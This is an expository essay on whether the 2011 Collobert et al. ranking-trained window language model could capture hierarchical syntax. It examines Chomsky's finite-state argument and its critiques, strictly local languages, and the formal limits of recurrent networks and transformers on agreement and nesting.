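# Can a language model trained by ranking learn hierarchical syntax?

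## The objective, and the objection its authors raised

Hierarchical syntax is the organisation of a sentence into phrases inside phrases, so that the rules of a language refer to phrases and not to word positions. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to score strings of words, giving higher scores to strings that look more like the language. Most language models learn by predicting words. Collobert, Weston and colleagues at the research laboratory NEC Labs America instead trained a neural network to score real stretches of text higher than damaged copies. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), they reported that this produced useful numerical descriptions of words. They also asked whether this kind of training could capture hierarchical syntax, and gave a reason to think it could not.

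### Phrases and agreement

Linguists often show phrase structure with brackets. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, analysed the sentence "the man took the book", which divides like this:

((the man) (took (the book)))

"The man" and "the book" are noun phrases, and "took the book" is a verb phrase with a noun phrase inside it. A grammar that works with phrases needs only one definition of a noun phrase, which applies to subjects, objects, and noun phrases inside other noun phrases.

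Brackets are a linguist's analysis and don't appear in a model's output, so researchers look for places where the bracketing affects the words. They usually use agreement, the matching of word forms, as between a subject and its verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, give the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the singular noun "cabinet" is right next to the verb. A rule about positions, such as "match the most recent noun", wrongly produces "is". Choosing the right verb form in general requires finding the subject noun phrase, taking its main noun, and ignoring any nouns in the phrases attached to it.

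The distance between subject and verb also has no limit. Another of their examples begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". Ten words separate "building" from "is", and a speaker could always add more. Linzen and colleagues conclude that no n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n−1 words before it, can capture agreement with a fixed n.

A network can get agreement right without hierarchical syntax more often than these examples suggest. When the same researchers trained a network on only the nouns before each verb, in order, it still chose the right verb form about 95% of the time on Wikipedia sentences. Subjects are usually close to their verbs, so a high overall score on agreement is weak evidence of hierarchical syntax. Sentences where a noun of the wrong number comes between the subject and the verb are more informative.

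### The 2011 language model

Given the words so far, a conventional language model assigns every word in its dictionary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) replaced this with the simpler task of telling whether a piece of text is genuine or fake. Their network outputs a score, a single number on no particular scale, which is meaningful only when compared with the score of another piece of text.

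The 2011 paper kept this design and describes the scores as measuring the "acceptability" of a text. In linguistics, acceptability is how natural a sentence sounds to speakers, while grammaticality is conformity to the rules of the language. The network had information about neither, because it was trained only on text and on text that the researchers had altered.

The model's input is a fixed-length window of 11 consecutive words. The middle word has five words on each side, so the model can use what follows it as well as what precedes it.

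1. A lookup table replaces each word with its embedding, a list of 50 numbers that represents the word. Training sets these numbers; nobody assigns them a meaning. Because the researchers converted the text to lower case, they added 5 more numbers per word to record capitalisation. Eleven words at 55 numbers each make 605 numbers.
2. A hidden layer of 100 units takes in all 605. Each unit computes a weighted sum, adds a constant, and clips the result to lie between −1 and 1.
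3. One last weighted sum turns the 100 results into the score, f(x), of the window x.

With a dictionary of 100,000 words, the word table holds 5 million adjustable numbers, roughly 99% of the model's total. The rest of the model, which combines eleven words at a time, holds about 61,000. No step in the calculation corresponds to building a phrase. All eleven words enter the hidden layer together, so the model does not combine "the" and "cabinet" with each other before combining them with the rest.

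Collobert and colleagues trained two such models. The first trained for about four weeks on the November 2007 English Wikipedia, which had about 631 million words. Its dictionary started with the 5,000 most common words and grew in stages to 100,000. The second model had the same dimensions and started from the first one's embeddings. It trained for three more weeks on Wikipedia plus 221 million words of Reuters news, with a dictionary of 130,000 words. Neither corpus had grammatical annotation.

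The researchers chose the figure of 11 words by limited trial and error, not from a theory of how far apart grammatically related words can be. Training was too slow for them to search the possible settings properly, so they trained a few candidates for some days, kept the best, varied them slightly and repeated, a procedure they called "breeding". They thought many other settings would have done almost as well.

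### The ranking criterion

Training means adjusting the network's numbers to make some quantity small. Here that quantity is

Σ (over x in X) Σ (over w in D) max{0, 1 − f(x) + f(x^(w))}

X is the collection of all 11-word windows in the training text, and D is the dictionary. The corrupted window x^(w) is the window x with its middle word replaced by the dictionary word w. For every real window and every dictionary word, the formula subtracts the real window's score from 1, adds the corrupted window's score, and counts the result if it is above zero. The 1 is a margin, so a pair adds nothing to the total once the real window scores at least one point higher than its corrupted version.

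In the sentence about the keys, the window with "are" in the middle has "The keys to the cabinet" as the five words to its left. If the network gives this window a score of 2.3 and the version with "is" a score of 1.9, the order is right, but the gap of 0.4 is less than 1, so the term comes to 1 − 2.3 + 1.9 = 0.6. A training step then changes the network to raise the first score and lower the second. If the replacement is "banana" and its window scores −0.5, the sum is 1 − 2.3 − 0.5 = −1.8, which counts as zero, and the network doesn't change.

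Replacing "are" with "is" produces a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, one grammatical and one not. Nearly all of the 100,000 words would instead spoil the window for some cruder reason, as "banana" does, and a few would do no harm. "The keys to the cabinet were on the table" is good English, yet the formula treats it like any other corrupted window. Collobert and colleagues speak of "legal" and "incorrect" phrases, but "incorrect" can only mean that some other word stood in the middle at that point in the corpus.

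This kind of formula is standard. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) calls it a margin-based ranking loss and recommends it when a researcher has only positive examples and must corrupt them to make negative ones.

The 2011 group had two reasons for preferring the ranking criterion to cross-entropy, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the word that actually occurs. First, ranking takes less computation. To turn scores into probabilities, a model has to compute a total over the whole dictionary, whereas a ranking step needs one real window, one random word and two scores. Second, they argued that the most frequent phrases largely determine the value of the cross-entropy, while for learning syntax "rare but legal phrases are no less significant than common phrases". They added that cross-entropy seemed to leave little room for improvement.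 They estimated that only about 0.2 bits per character separated human guessers from simple n-gram models, and everything the humans knew about grammar and the world had to fit into that gap. Although the group chose ranking partly for the sake of syntax, they went on to raise a doubt about it.

### A "fatal flaw"

The doubt appears in a short section called "Ranking and Language", which starts with semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom. In "John ate the apple", John is the eater and the apple is the thing eaten. Researchers widely agreed that this task requires syntax. The best systems took parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's phrases, as input, and the comparison system in the 2011 paper took six per sentence. The parsers that produced those trees had a good deal of grammatical knowledge built in.

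Collobert and colleagues used no trees because they hoped the network would pick up the same information from raw text. They granted that one could fairly ask whether the ranking criterion had the "conceptual capability" to capture hierarchical information, since ranking windows looks unrelated to learning a grammar. They stated the objection as "The lack of hierarchical representation seems a fatal flaw" and cited Chomsky's 1956 paper, in which he argues that no finite-state grammar, a device with a fixed number of states that produces a sentence word by word, can generate all and only the sentences of English.

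They answer with an idea from another linguist, Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1968 that one can discover the structure of a language by comparing how acceptable sentences are when a single word changes. The ranking criterion also compares texts that differ in a single word, so they saw "solid reasons to believe" that it has the potential to capture strong syntactic information. This is an argument by analogy, and the section includes no experiment to support it. They end the section by conceding that the structure of their own language models is "probably too restrictive for such goals" and that their system uses only the embeddings. Later in the paper, they added parse trees to their role labeller's input and its results improved, so the embeddings had not made the trees redundant.

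### Window, criterion, representation

The argument shifts between three subjects. The doubt is about the ranking criterion, the work cited to support it is about a class of grammars, and the concession is about the structure of one network. Someone could accept any one of these complaints and reject the others, so they should be considered separately.

The 2011 language models score windows of 11 words, so a score cannot depend on any word outside its window. "Keys" and "are" fit inside one window, but "building" and "is" in the Kilgore Bank sentence do not. This limit doesn't depend on the training objective, so a model trained to output probabilities from the same window would share it. Collobert and Weston had already written in 2008 that windows fail at role labelling because a word's role often depends on words far away. For that task, both the 2008 and 2011 papers used a network that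 reads the whole sentence, but the 2011 language models kept the window.

*From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (Bottou, 2011), written the same year by one of the 2011 authors, proposes applying the same criterion to a network that builds trees. One module takes the vectors (lists of numbers) for two neighbouring pieces of a sentence and merges them into one vector of the same length. Repeated merging reduces a whole sentence to a single vector, and the order of the merges amounts to a bracketing. A second module scores each merged piece for how meaningful it is, and the best bracketing is the one with the highest total score. For training, Bottou suggests replacing a random word in a genuine segment and using a ranking loss to push the scores of the damaged pieces below those of the genuine ones.

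Bottou's results were slight. In a preliminary run on five-word segments with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the vector for "last year" ended up close to those for "first year" and "same year". But two words can only be bracketed one way, so this doesn't show whether such a network would divide a longer segment as a linguist would. The proposal does show that ranking can be used without flat windows. Earlier researchers had likewise used cross-entropy both with short-context networks and, in work by Klein and Manning that the 2011 paper mentions in a footnote, with binary trees.

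That leaves the phrase "lack of hierarchical representation". The 2011 network has no component that stores a tree. It has distributed representations, in which information is spread over many numbers and no single number has to stand for a symbol. Researchers still dispute whether such a network must therefore lack hierarchy. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer critics who call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models of word strings. They argue that a model that learned from strings isn't necessarily limited to representing strings. They point out that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound. There are also well-known grammars that both assign probabilities to strings and build trees.

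This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it applies whether the training objective is prediction or ranking. But it shows only that nothing in principle prevents a network from representing hierarchy. Futrell and Mahowald themselves say that whether a given network does so is an empirical matter, and the networks they defend are vastly larger than one with 100 hidden units. The 2011 model's hidden layer might conceivably have encoded, for one particular window, that "keys" and not "cabinet" governs the verb. However, the researchers carried only the lookup table over to their other tasks, and it gives "keys" the same 50 numbers in every sentence, whether or not it is the subject.

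## Chomsky's argument that English is not a finite-state language

In the paper that Collobert and colleagues cited for their "fatal flaw", Chomsky treats a language as a set of strings and a grammar as a device that produces all and only those strings. The simplest device that can produce infinitely many sentences is a finite-state grammar. He argued that no such grammar fits English, a conclusion that is more widely accepted today than his proof of it.

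### The 1956 proof

A finite-state grammar produces a word each time it moves along a connection between its states. A sentence is the string of words it produces on a trip that starts from a special state, S0, and ends back there. In his 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky gives a small example, which takes four states in the 1956 format:

| From | Word produced | To |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | the | S1 |
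| S1 | old | S1 |
| S1 | man | S2 |
| S1 | men | S3 |
| S2 | comes | S0 |
| S3 | come | S0 |

This grammar produces "the man comes", "the old old men come" and infinitely many other sentences, because the device can go round the "old" loop any number of times. It gets the verb right because "man" and "men" lead to different states. The same method works over any distance. Chomsky describes a three-state device that produces only strings with an a at both ends or a c at both ends, and any number of b's between. So unlimited distance between subject and verb is not enough to rule out a finite-state grammar, though it rules out every n-gram model. A finite-state grammar fails when a sentence can open any number of dependencies before it closes them.

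In Chomsky's definition, a sentence has an (i, j)-dependency, where position j comes after position i, if some change to word i makes it a non-sentence and some further change to word j makes it a sentence again. "The man is here" has a (2, 3)-dependency because changing "man" to "men" makes it ungrammatical, and then changing "is" to "are" makes it grammatical again. A dependency set is a collection of these pairs in which no position appears twice and all the first positions come before all the second positions. At some point in the sentence, therefore, the first word of every pair has appeared but none of the second words has.

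Chomsky claimed that if a sentence has a dependency set with m members, any finite-state grammar for its language needs at least 2^m states. The reasoning is easiest to see in one of his artificial languages, the mirror-image language, where each sentence is a string of a's and b's followed by the same string backwards, as in "abba". There are 2^m possible first halves of length m, and each needs a different second half. If two first halves left the grammar in the same state, it could finish either one with the other's ending and produce a string that isn't a mirror image. First halves of ten letters therefore require at least 1,024 states, and no fixed number of states is enough for every length.

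A similar argument covers the language a^n b^n, which consists of "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on. If a device with k states could produce it, at least two of the strings with n from 1 to k + 1 would put the device in the same state after their last a, because there are more strings than states. The device could then follow the a's of one string with the b's of the other, which would produce a string with unequal numbers of a's and b's.

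Chomsky concluded that in any finite-state language there must be an upper limit on the size of dependency sets. He then offered three English sentence frames to show that English has no such limit:

- If S1, then S2.
- Either S3, or S4.
- The man who said that S5, is arriving today.

Each S stands for a declarative sentence, which may itself be built from one of the frames. For example, one such sentence is "If either the man who said that it would rain is arriving today or the trains are late, then we should wait." The words "if", "either" and "man" are paired with "then", "or" and "is", and the second members of the pairs appear in reverse order, as in the mirror-image language. Chomsky saw no limit to how deep this nesting could go.

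Chomsky also gave the argument in a short MIT report, *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* (1956), where he pointed out that it does not rule out grammars with phrases. Four rules produce the whole mirror-image language: rewrite Z as aZa, bZb, aa or bb. Z is a phrase that can contain another Z, and each rule puts the same letter at both ends, so the two ends of each phrase always match.

### Where the proof breaks down

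Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, judges the 1956 argument invalid because its definition of dependency is faulty. The language consisting of all strings of a's and b's with an even number of b's shows the problem. It can be produced with just two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

In the sentence made of twenty a's, changing the first a to a b makes the number of b's odd, so the string is no longer a sentence. Changing the eleventh a to a b as well makes it a sentence again. The same is true of the second and twelfth, the third and thirteenth, and so on, which gives a dependency set with ten members. By Chomsky's count, the language needs at least 1,024 states. Longer strings of a's have dependency sets of any size, so by his test the language would not be finite-state, even though two states can produce it.

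The definition fails because it checks each pair separately. Changing the first two a's together leaves an even number of b's, so the string is still a sentence without any further change. When Chomsky reprinted the paper in 1965, he changed the definition and credited E. Assmuss with spotting a defect. The new version requires the pattern to hold for every combination of the dependencies, which rules out this counterexample.

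Pullum also reports that Svenonius, who reviewed the original paper, rejected the figure of 2^m and said that m states would do. A version of a^n b^n limited to ten a's and ten b's supports the objection, though not the exact number. Its longest sentence has ten dependencies (Chomsky counted deleting a letter as changing it), but about twenty states, far fewer than 2^10, can produce the whole language. This error matters less than the other one because the proof would work with any figure that grew steadily with m.

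The step from mathematics to English is weaker still. Pullum complains that even in 1965 Chomsky only listed the frames and asserted that they have the required property. English allows "if" without "then", as in "If it rains, we'll stay in", and "then" without "if", as in "She locked the door, then she left". The numbers of "if"s and "then"s in a sentence therefore don't have to match, unlike those of the a's and b's. According to Pullum, Daly spent many pages in 1974 trying to construct a sound argument from Chomsky's examples but could not see how the word pairs produced the dependencies, and neither could Pullum. However, Chomsky called his account in *Syntactic Structures* a "rough indication" of how a proof would go, and he listed among its assumptions that strings like "either S1, then S2" are not English.

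Chomsky's argument has a further gap, because a finite-state language can have parts that are not finite-state, and he wrote only of finding "subparts" of English with mirror-image properties. For example, a grammar with a single state and two loops produces every string of a's and b's. These include all the mirror-image strings, but no finite-state grammar can produce only those. Finding nested sentences in English therefore does not prove that English is not finite-state unless someone also shows that it excludes the badly nested ones.

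### A sound version

A better proof uses centre-embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, with words of the outer clause on both sides. The Cambridge lecture notes *Formal models of language* give the example "The luggage that the passengers that the storm delayed checked arrived". The three nouns come before the three verbs, and the last noun is the subject of the first verb.

Pullum, in *Syntactic and Semantic Parsability* (1984), adapted the proof from a suggestion by Brandt Corstius. It goes as follows.

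1. If two languages are both finite-state, the strings they have in common also form a finite-state language. To produce them, run the two devices side by side and let them move only when both produce the same word. Each has finitely many states, so there are finitely many pairs of states.
2. Take the set of strings made up of "a white male", then any number of repetitions of "whom a white male", then any number of repetitions of "hired", then "another white male". A finite-state grammar with a couple of loops produces this set, because the two numbers needn't match.
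3. Pick out the strings in this set that are English sentences. "A white male hired another white male" is one, and so is "A white male whom a white male hired hired another white male". In general there must be exactly one more "hired" than "whom a white male".
4. No finite-state grammar can produce exactly those strings, for the same reason that none can produce a^n b^n.
5. If English were a finite-state language, step 1 would make the strings picked out in step 3 finite-state too. They are not, so neither is English.

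This avoids the problem with subparts because it considers which strings in the set are *not* English. The result also holds even if some speakers accept sentences with a missing verb, as long as they reject sentences with an extra verb.

The same method repairs the argument from one of Chomsky's own frames. A string made of some number of repetitions of "the man who said that", then "it rained", then some number of repetitions of "is here" is an English sentence only when the two numbers are equal. If Chomsky had built his proof on this frame and left out "if" and "either", he would have needed only step 1 to complete it.

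### Is embedding unlimited?

The repaired proof still depends on a disputable premise, that English allows embedding to any depth. If sentences with more than three levels of embedding were not English, step 3 would pick out a short list of strings, and a finite-state grammar can produce any finite list.

Centre-embedding is shallow in actual use. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages, including English, Finnish and Latin. The deepest written example had three levels, and multiple centre-embedding was practically absent from speech. An object relative clause inside another, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", never occurred. Pullum's proof relies on this pattern from its third sentence onwards.

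Deep centre-embedding may be easier to find outside European languages. Pullum cites a report that centre-embedding is more common and more acceptable in several Central Sudanic languages. In one of them, Moru, the words for "My brother's chief wife's black dog is dead" come in the order "dog wife brother me of of of is-dead", and the order that would avoid the nesting is ungrammatical. Three levels of nesting are therefore part of ordinary grammar in Moru, but this is far from showing that there is no limit.

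Speakers' judgments don't settle the question either. In *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (1985), Kornai argues that all natural languages are finite-state, and cites experiments from the 1960s on sentences such as "the boss editor authors the newspaper hired liked hates laughed". That sentence has the right number of verbs for its nouns, but English speakers reacted the same way to a version with an extra verb at the end, which no grammar of English allows. Chomsky's position was that the first string is grammatical but unacceptable. This view is coherent, but it means that speakers' reactions can't be the evidence for unlimited embedding. In *Patterns and factors in natural systems* (2012), a set of lecture slides on grammar and computation, Stabler calls the evidence "shaky" and asks why linguists shouldn't assume a fuzzy boundary at around two embeddings, with three as marginal.

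Kornai also argues from biology that the brain is a finite-state device, because it has a limited number of neurons, each with a limited number of distinguishable states. This is true, but it doesn't determine the best way to describe what the brain does. A pocket calculator is a finite-state device too, and the rules of addition describe it far better than a list of its states. Pullum mentions proposals that hearers work like a machine with a stack of limited depth (a stack is a store in which the last item in is the first out). Such a machine is equivalent to a finite automaton, though its description still refers to nesting.

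In 1956 Chomsky anticipated the objection that sentences have a maximum length. He dismissed any fixed limit as an "arbitrary decree", and said that linguists assume languages to be infinite in order to simplify the description. He conceded that with a limit, a finite-state grammar of English would be possible, but said it would be "so complex as to be of little use or interest". A grammar with phrases can define a noun phrase once, whereas a finite-state grammar has to repeat the definition for every combination of unfinished phrases. This argument seems stronger, and it doesn't depend on languages being infinite. But it is a claim about convenience, not a proof that a finite-state grammar of English is impossible.

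Kornai estimated an upper bound on the number of states a finite-state grammar would need. He sorted the words of a language into at most 10,000 classes and assumed that a speaker can always finish an incomplete sentence in four words or fewer. This gives at most 10,000^4, or 10^16, states, though he thought the true figure was nearer 10,000. The four-word assumption already limits the depth of embedding, so we can't use these numbers to decide whether such a limit exists. They do suggest that a finite-state grammar for English with shallow embedding might be small enough for a computer.

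The number of states in a finite-state grammar is a poor measure of how complex a language is for a neural network. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, studied strings of correctly nested brackets, with k kinds of bracket and at most m open at any time. Because of the limit m, a finite-state grammar can produce such a language, but it needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers, its units. With 100,000 kinds of bracket and a depth of three, a construction that gives each state its own unit would need 10^20 units, while theirs needs 150.

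The network needs few units because it uses a distributed representation. Its units together store a stack of the open brackets, with each bracket written as a code of about 17 binary digits. An opening bracket adds a code to the stack and a closing bracket removes one. Even a few units have a very large number of combined states, and the network uses the same mechanism at every level of nesting. Hewitt and colleagues also proved that no other method of updating a fixed set of numbers can do much better.

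This weakens Chomsky's complexity argument as applied to networks. Any recurrent network whose units have fixed precision is a finite-state device, since its units can take only finitely many combinations of values. Yet this one represents nesting directly and compactly, so a finite-state device can represent hierarchy. The bracket result shows what a network could do with suitably chosen weights, but it doesn't show that training on text would find those weights, and English is much messier than brackets.

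### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about which set of strings a grammar produces, whatever structure it gives them. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (2025) draws the standard distinction between weak generative capacity, the ability to produce the right set of strings, and strong generative capacity, the ability to also give them the right structures. The early mathematical work on classes of grammars concerned only weak capacity. But hierarchical syntax is a matter of structure, and a finite-state grammar can produce "the man took the book" without treating "the book" as a unit.

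A model that gives scores does not define a set of strings until someone decides which scores count as grammatical. Models that predict words give every string some probability, so Hewitt and colleagues chose a small threshold and counted a string as part of the language if every word in it had at least that probability, given the words before it. The 2011 model's scores are purely comparative, so it would need some other rule. The theorem also concerns an exact match between grammar and language. A finite-state grammar could be right about every English sentence with up to five levels of embedding and still not match English exactly. Chomsky's argument against statistical approximations to English, which uses "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as its example, doesn't rest on this proof.

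The theorem is about which grammars can describe a language, not how they are learned. Its definitions include no training text or objective, so it gives no reason to prefer cross-entropy to ranking. Yang and Piantadosi, in *One model for the learning of language* (2022), start from the devices in Chomsky's paper and ask which of them could be learned from examples. Their program learned 82 grammars, including fragments of natural languages, from small amounts of data.

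Taken literally, the theorem rules out nothing for the 2011 language model. The model scores windows of 11 words from a dictionary of 100,000, so there are only 10^55 possible windows, and every finite set is a finite-state language. If the model has a formal weakness, it comes from the window's width, which is a much tighter restriction than having a finite number of states. Chomsky's three-state device can match the two ends of a string however many b's separate them, which a model limited to 11 symbols at a time cannot do.

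## What a model that sees only short windows can represent

A finite-state grammar can carry a little information from the start of a sentence to its end, because its state can depend on how the sentence began. A model that checks one short stretch of text at a time can't do this, and the sets of strings it can recognize are the strictly local languages, a small subset of the finite-state languages.

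### Strictly local languages

*Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) gives the standard definition, in which a window length k and a list of permitted blocks of k consecutive symbols define a language. A string belongs to the language if every block in it is on the list. Markers at the two ends of the string count as symbols, so the list also determines how a string may begin and end.

Chomsky's grammar for sentences like "the old old men come" needs a window of only two words. It can be written as a list of permitted pairs, together with the permitted first and last words: "the old", "old old", "the man", "old man", "man comes", "the men", "old men" and "men come". Leaving out "man come" and "men comes" ensures that the verb agrees with the noun, because the two are always adjacent. Pullum points out that this is the only infinite finite-state language given in *Syntactic Structures*,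 and that it is about as simple as an infinite language of any interest can be. He sees signs that the book confuses finite-state languages with strictly local ones. He blames the same confusion for later claims that monkeys can learn any finite-state language. Those claims rested on experiments with patterns that a two-symbol window can check.

Each increase in window length lets a model represent new languages. *On the Generative Capacity of Contextual Grammars* (2022) cites a family of examples in which an a and a fixed number of b's repeat. With two b's, the strings are "abb", "abbabb" and so on. A model with a window of two has to allow "ab", "bb" and "ba", so it also allows "abbb". A model with a window of three can exclude "bbb" and represent the language exactly, but it fails when the number of b's is three.

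No window length is enough for all the finite-state languages. *Strictly Locally Testable and Resources Restricted Control Languages in Tree-Controlled Grammars*, a 2023 paper, proves this using the set of strings of a's and b's that contain at least one b. A device with two states can recognise this set. One string in it is a long run of a's, then a b, then another long run of a's. For this string to pass, the list of permitted blocks must include blocks containing only a's at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. A long string of only a's then passes too, although it has no b.

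Chomsky's three-state device fails a related test. If two strings in a strictly local language with a window of k symbols share a stretch of k − 1 symbols, swapping what follows it must give another string in the language. The device produces an a, ten b's and an a, and also a c, ten b's and a c. These strings share ten b's, so any model with a window of 11 that accepts both must also accept an a, ten b's and a c, which the device never produces. The same argument works for longer windows with more b's. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) places n-gram models among the strictly local languages, directly above the finite languages.

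One way to judge grammaticality with the 2011 language model's scores is to accept a string if every window in it reaches a minimum score. The accepted strings then form a strictly local language with k = 11. Strictly local grammars are weaker than the finite-state grammars Chomsky had already rejected as too weak for English, so the model's limits don't depend on whether his proof is sound.

### A subject out of reach

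In "The keys to the cabinet by the old door are", the word "keys" is eight words before "are". The ranking criterion of Collobert and colleagues compares "are" with "is" only in the window centered on the verb. The five words to the left of the verb in that window are "cabinet by the old door", which would be the same if the subject were "key". The comparison therefore can't use the subject, though the words to the right might happen to indicate its number, as in "are both rusty".

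Three other windows contain both "keys" and "are". Their middle words are "cabinet", "by" and the "the" before "old". In training, the criterion compares these windows only with copies that change the middle word and keep the verb. Their scores could still depend on whether the verb agrees with "keys", so the total score over all the windows might favour the right verb.

A longer sentence removes this possibility. In "The keys to the cabinet by the old door in the back room are", "are" comes 12 words after "keys", so no 11-word window holds both. The 2011 criterion applies to windows, so comparing whole sentences requires a rule for combining the window scores, and the simplest is to add them.

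Let S(n, v) be the total for the sentence with subject noun n and verb v, with all the other words unchanged. Each window contains the noun, or the verb, or neither, so the total splits into three parts:

S(n, v) = A(n) + B(v) + C

A(n) is the sum for the windows with the noun, B(v) is the sum for the windows with the verb, and C is the sum for the rest. Now compare the two verbs, first after "keys" and then after "key":

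S(keys, are) − S(keys, is) = B(are) − B(is)

S(key, are) − S(key, is) = B(are) − B(is)

Neither difference depends on the noun, so the two are equal. Getting both cases right would require the first to be positive and the second to be negative, so the model can get at most one case right.

For instance, suppose the scores of the windows around the verb add up to 14.0 with "is" and 13.4 with "are", because the singular noun "room" comes just before the verb. The total is then 0.6 higher with "is" whether the sentence began with "keys" or "key". On a test made of such pairs, the model can get no more than half the answers right, which is what it would score by always choosing the same verb.

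The derivation holds however the network calculates a window's score, so a bigger network would have the same problem. A model trained with cross-entropy to predict each word from the ten before it would also have this problem, because its log probability for a sentence is a sum of terms that each depend on 11 consecutive words. Replacing the total with the average or the lowest window score doesn't help either.

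Adding scores is in one respect more powerful than checking a list of blocks. A scorer could give 1 for each a and −1 for each b and accept any total of zero or more. This picks out the strings with at least as many a's as b's, which no finite-state grammar can do. But counting doesn't help with the keys, because the total can't depend on a combination of two words that never share a window.

### How much syntax fits into 11 words

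Most grammatical relations join words that are close together. In *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies*, Collins measured dependencies (links between a word and the word it modifies or completes) in *Wall Street Journal* text. About 74% joined neighbouring words, 95.6% had a distance of five or less, and 99.0% ten or less. Only about 6% had a verb between the two words.

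These figures make the window seem to cover more than it does, because Collins removed the punctuation and reduced each simple noun phrase to its main word before measuring, so "the old door" counted as one word. Counted this way, "keys" and "are" are five words apart in the shorter example and seven in the longer one, instead of eight and 12. But Collins also left out the links inside simple noun phrases, such as the one between "the" and "door". Nearly all of these are short, so including them would have raised the percentages.

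Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2022), in *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances*, measured the distances between syntactically linked words in parallel texts in 20 languages. In all 20, links became rarer with distance in two phases, with a break at around four or five words. Under one of the two annotation styles they tested, the average fitted values imply that each extra word of distance makes a link about half as common before the break, but only about a quarter less common after it. Putting these averages into their formula gives roughly 8% of links longer than five words, too long to fit in an 11-word window centred on either word. About 2% are longer than ten words and don't fit in any 11-word window.

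A 25-word sentence has 24 links, so two per cent comes to about one overlong link for every two such sentences. This estimate is rough because it averages over languages and sentence lengths.

A parser can do well without links between distant words. Eisner and Smith (2005), in *Parsing with Soft and Hard Constraints on Dependency Length*, made parsers for English and Chinese faster and more accurate by adding dependency length as a crude feature, though results for German were more mixed. They report similar improvements from hard limits on length. This suggests that a model that sees only short windows could still learn much of the syntax that matters in everyday text. It would fail on the sentences researchers use to test for hierarchy, where many words separate the subject from its verb.

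The window limits the distance between related words, but not how deeply clauses can be nested. "The luggage that the passengers that the storm delayed checked arrived" has one relative clause inside another and is exactly 11 words long. The formal argument doesn't rule out a function of 11 words that scores it correctly.

### Longer contexts

Current language models take in far more text at once, so both sentences about the keys fit easily, but a longer context leaves the models in the same formal class as before. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove that any model that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a finite vocabulary and a limited context is equivalent to a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state is a possible sequence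 of up to K tokens, where K is the maximum context length, so a vocabulary of T tokens gives roughly T^K states. A toy model with two symbols and a context of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and the researchers could write out the whole table of transition probabilities.

In 1956 Chomsky built his statistical approximations to English in the same way, with one state for each sequence of n words. By this classification, GPT-3 is an n-gram model with a very large n, since its context holds about 2,000 tokens. The derivation about "keys" and "are" also applies to GPT-3 for words too far apart to fit in its context.

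We learn little from the label, because it doesn't specify how the model calculates its probabilities. A traditional n-gram model counts how often each word follows each short sequence. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions for GPT-3 at about 10^9632, while its training text had 5 × 10^11 tokens. GPT-3 can't have learned the transitions one at a time, so it must calculate their probabilities in a way that applies to many contexts. Whether a network can represent syntax depends on which calculations its design allows.

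### What recurrent networks can express

A recurrent network has no window, so it can keep information about the subject for as long as necessary, but it can track only a limited number of unfinished phrases at once. In Hewitt and colleagues' construction for nested brackets, the number of units required grows with the depth of nesting, not with the distance between an opening bracket and its partner.

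Their proof that no recurrent method can do much better resembles Chomsky's argument about the mirror-image language. With k kinds of bracket, each of the k^m possible sequences of m open brackets must leave the network in a different state. A network with d units of p bits each has only 2^(dp) possible states, so d must be at least (m log₂ k) / p.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on samples of such strings. In this preliminary study, networks of about the size the theory suggests extrapolated well.

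### What transformers can express

The transformer, the standard design for large language models, processes all positions in a text in parallel rather than in sequence. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every position using attention, which takes a weighted average of the information at other positions, with weights that depend on how well the contents match. Attention can therefore connect any two words in the context in one step, however far apart they are. In hard attention, a simplified version that is easier to analyse, each position takes information only from the best match.

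However, some transformers can't do everything a finite-state grammar can. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers can tell whether the number of 1s in a string is even for strings of every length. A finite-state device can do this with two states. Such transformers also can't check whether brackets match when the brackets can nest to any depth.

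Hahn's proof sets a small fraction of the input symbols to values that attract the attention of every layer. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Flipping any single digit changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so a network that ignores some of the digits in a long string cannot always compute which it is.

Hahn proved a weaker result for ordinary, soft attention. Changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the network's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But with two kinds of bracket, one symbol far back can determine which closing bracket comes next. As strings get longer, the network's predictions therefore stay worse than the best possible ones by at least a fixed amount. This result is about how closely the predicted probabilities match the true ones. It leaves open whether the network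 could still rank the right bracket first by a tiny margin. Hahn notes that ruling out perfect accuracy would have settled a major open problem in complexity theory.

A hard-attention transformer can recognise a^n b^n. One attention step finds the length of the string, and the next checks for a b in the first half or an a in the second. This language is a standard example of one that isn't finite-state, yet the same kind of network fails on one of the simplest finite-state languages. Chomsky's classes of grammars therefore don't predict which languages are easy or hard for transformers, which is another reason not to treat the 1956 result as a conclusion about neural networks.

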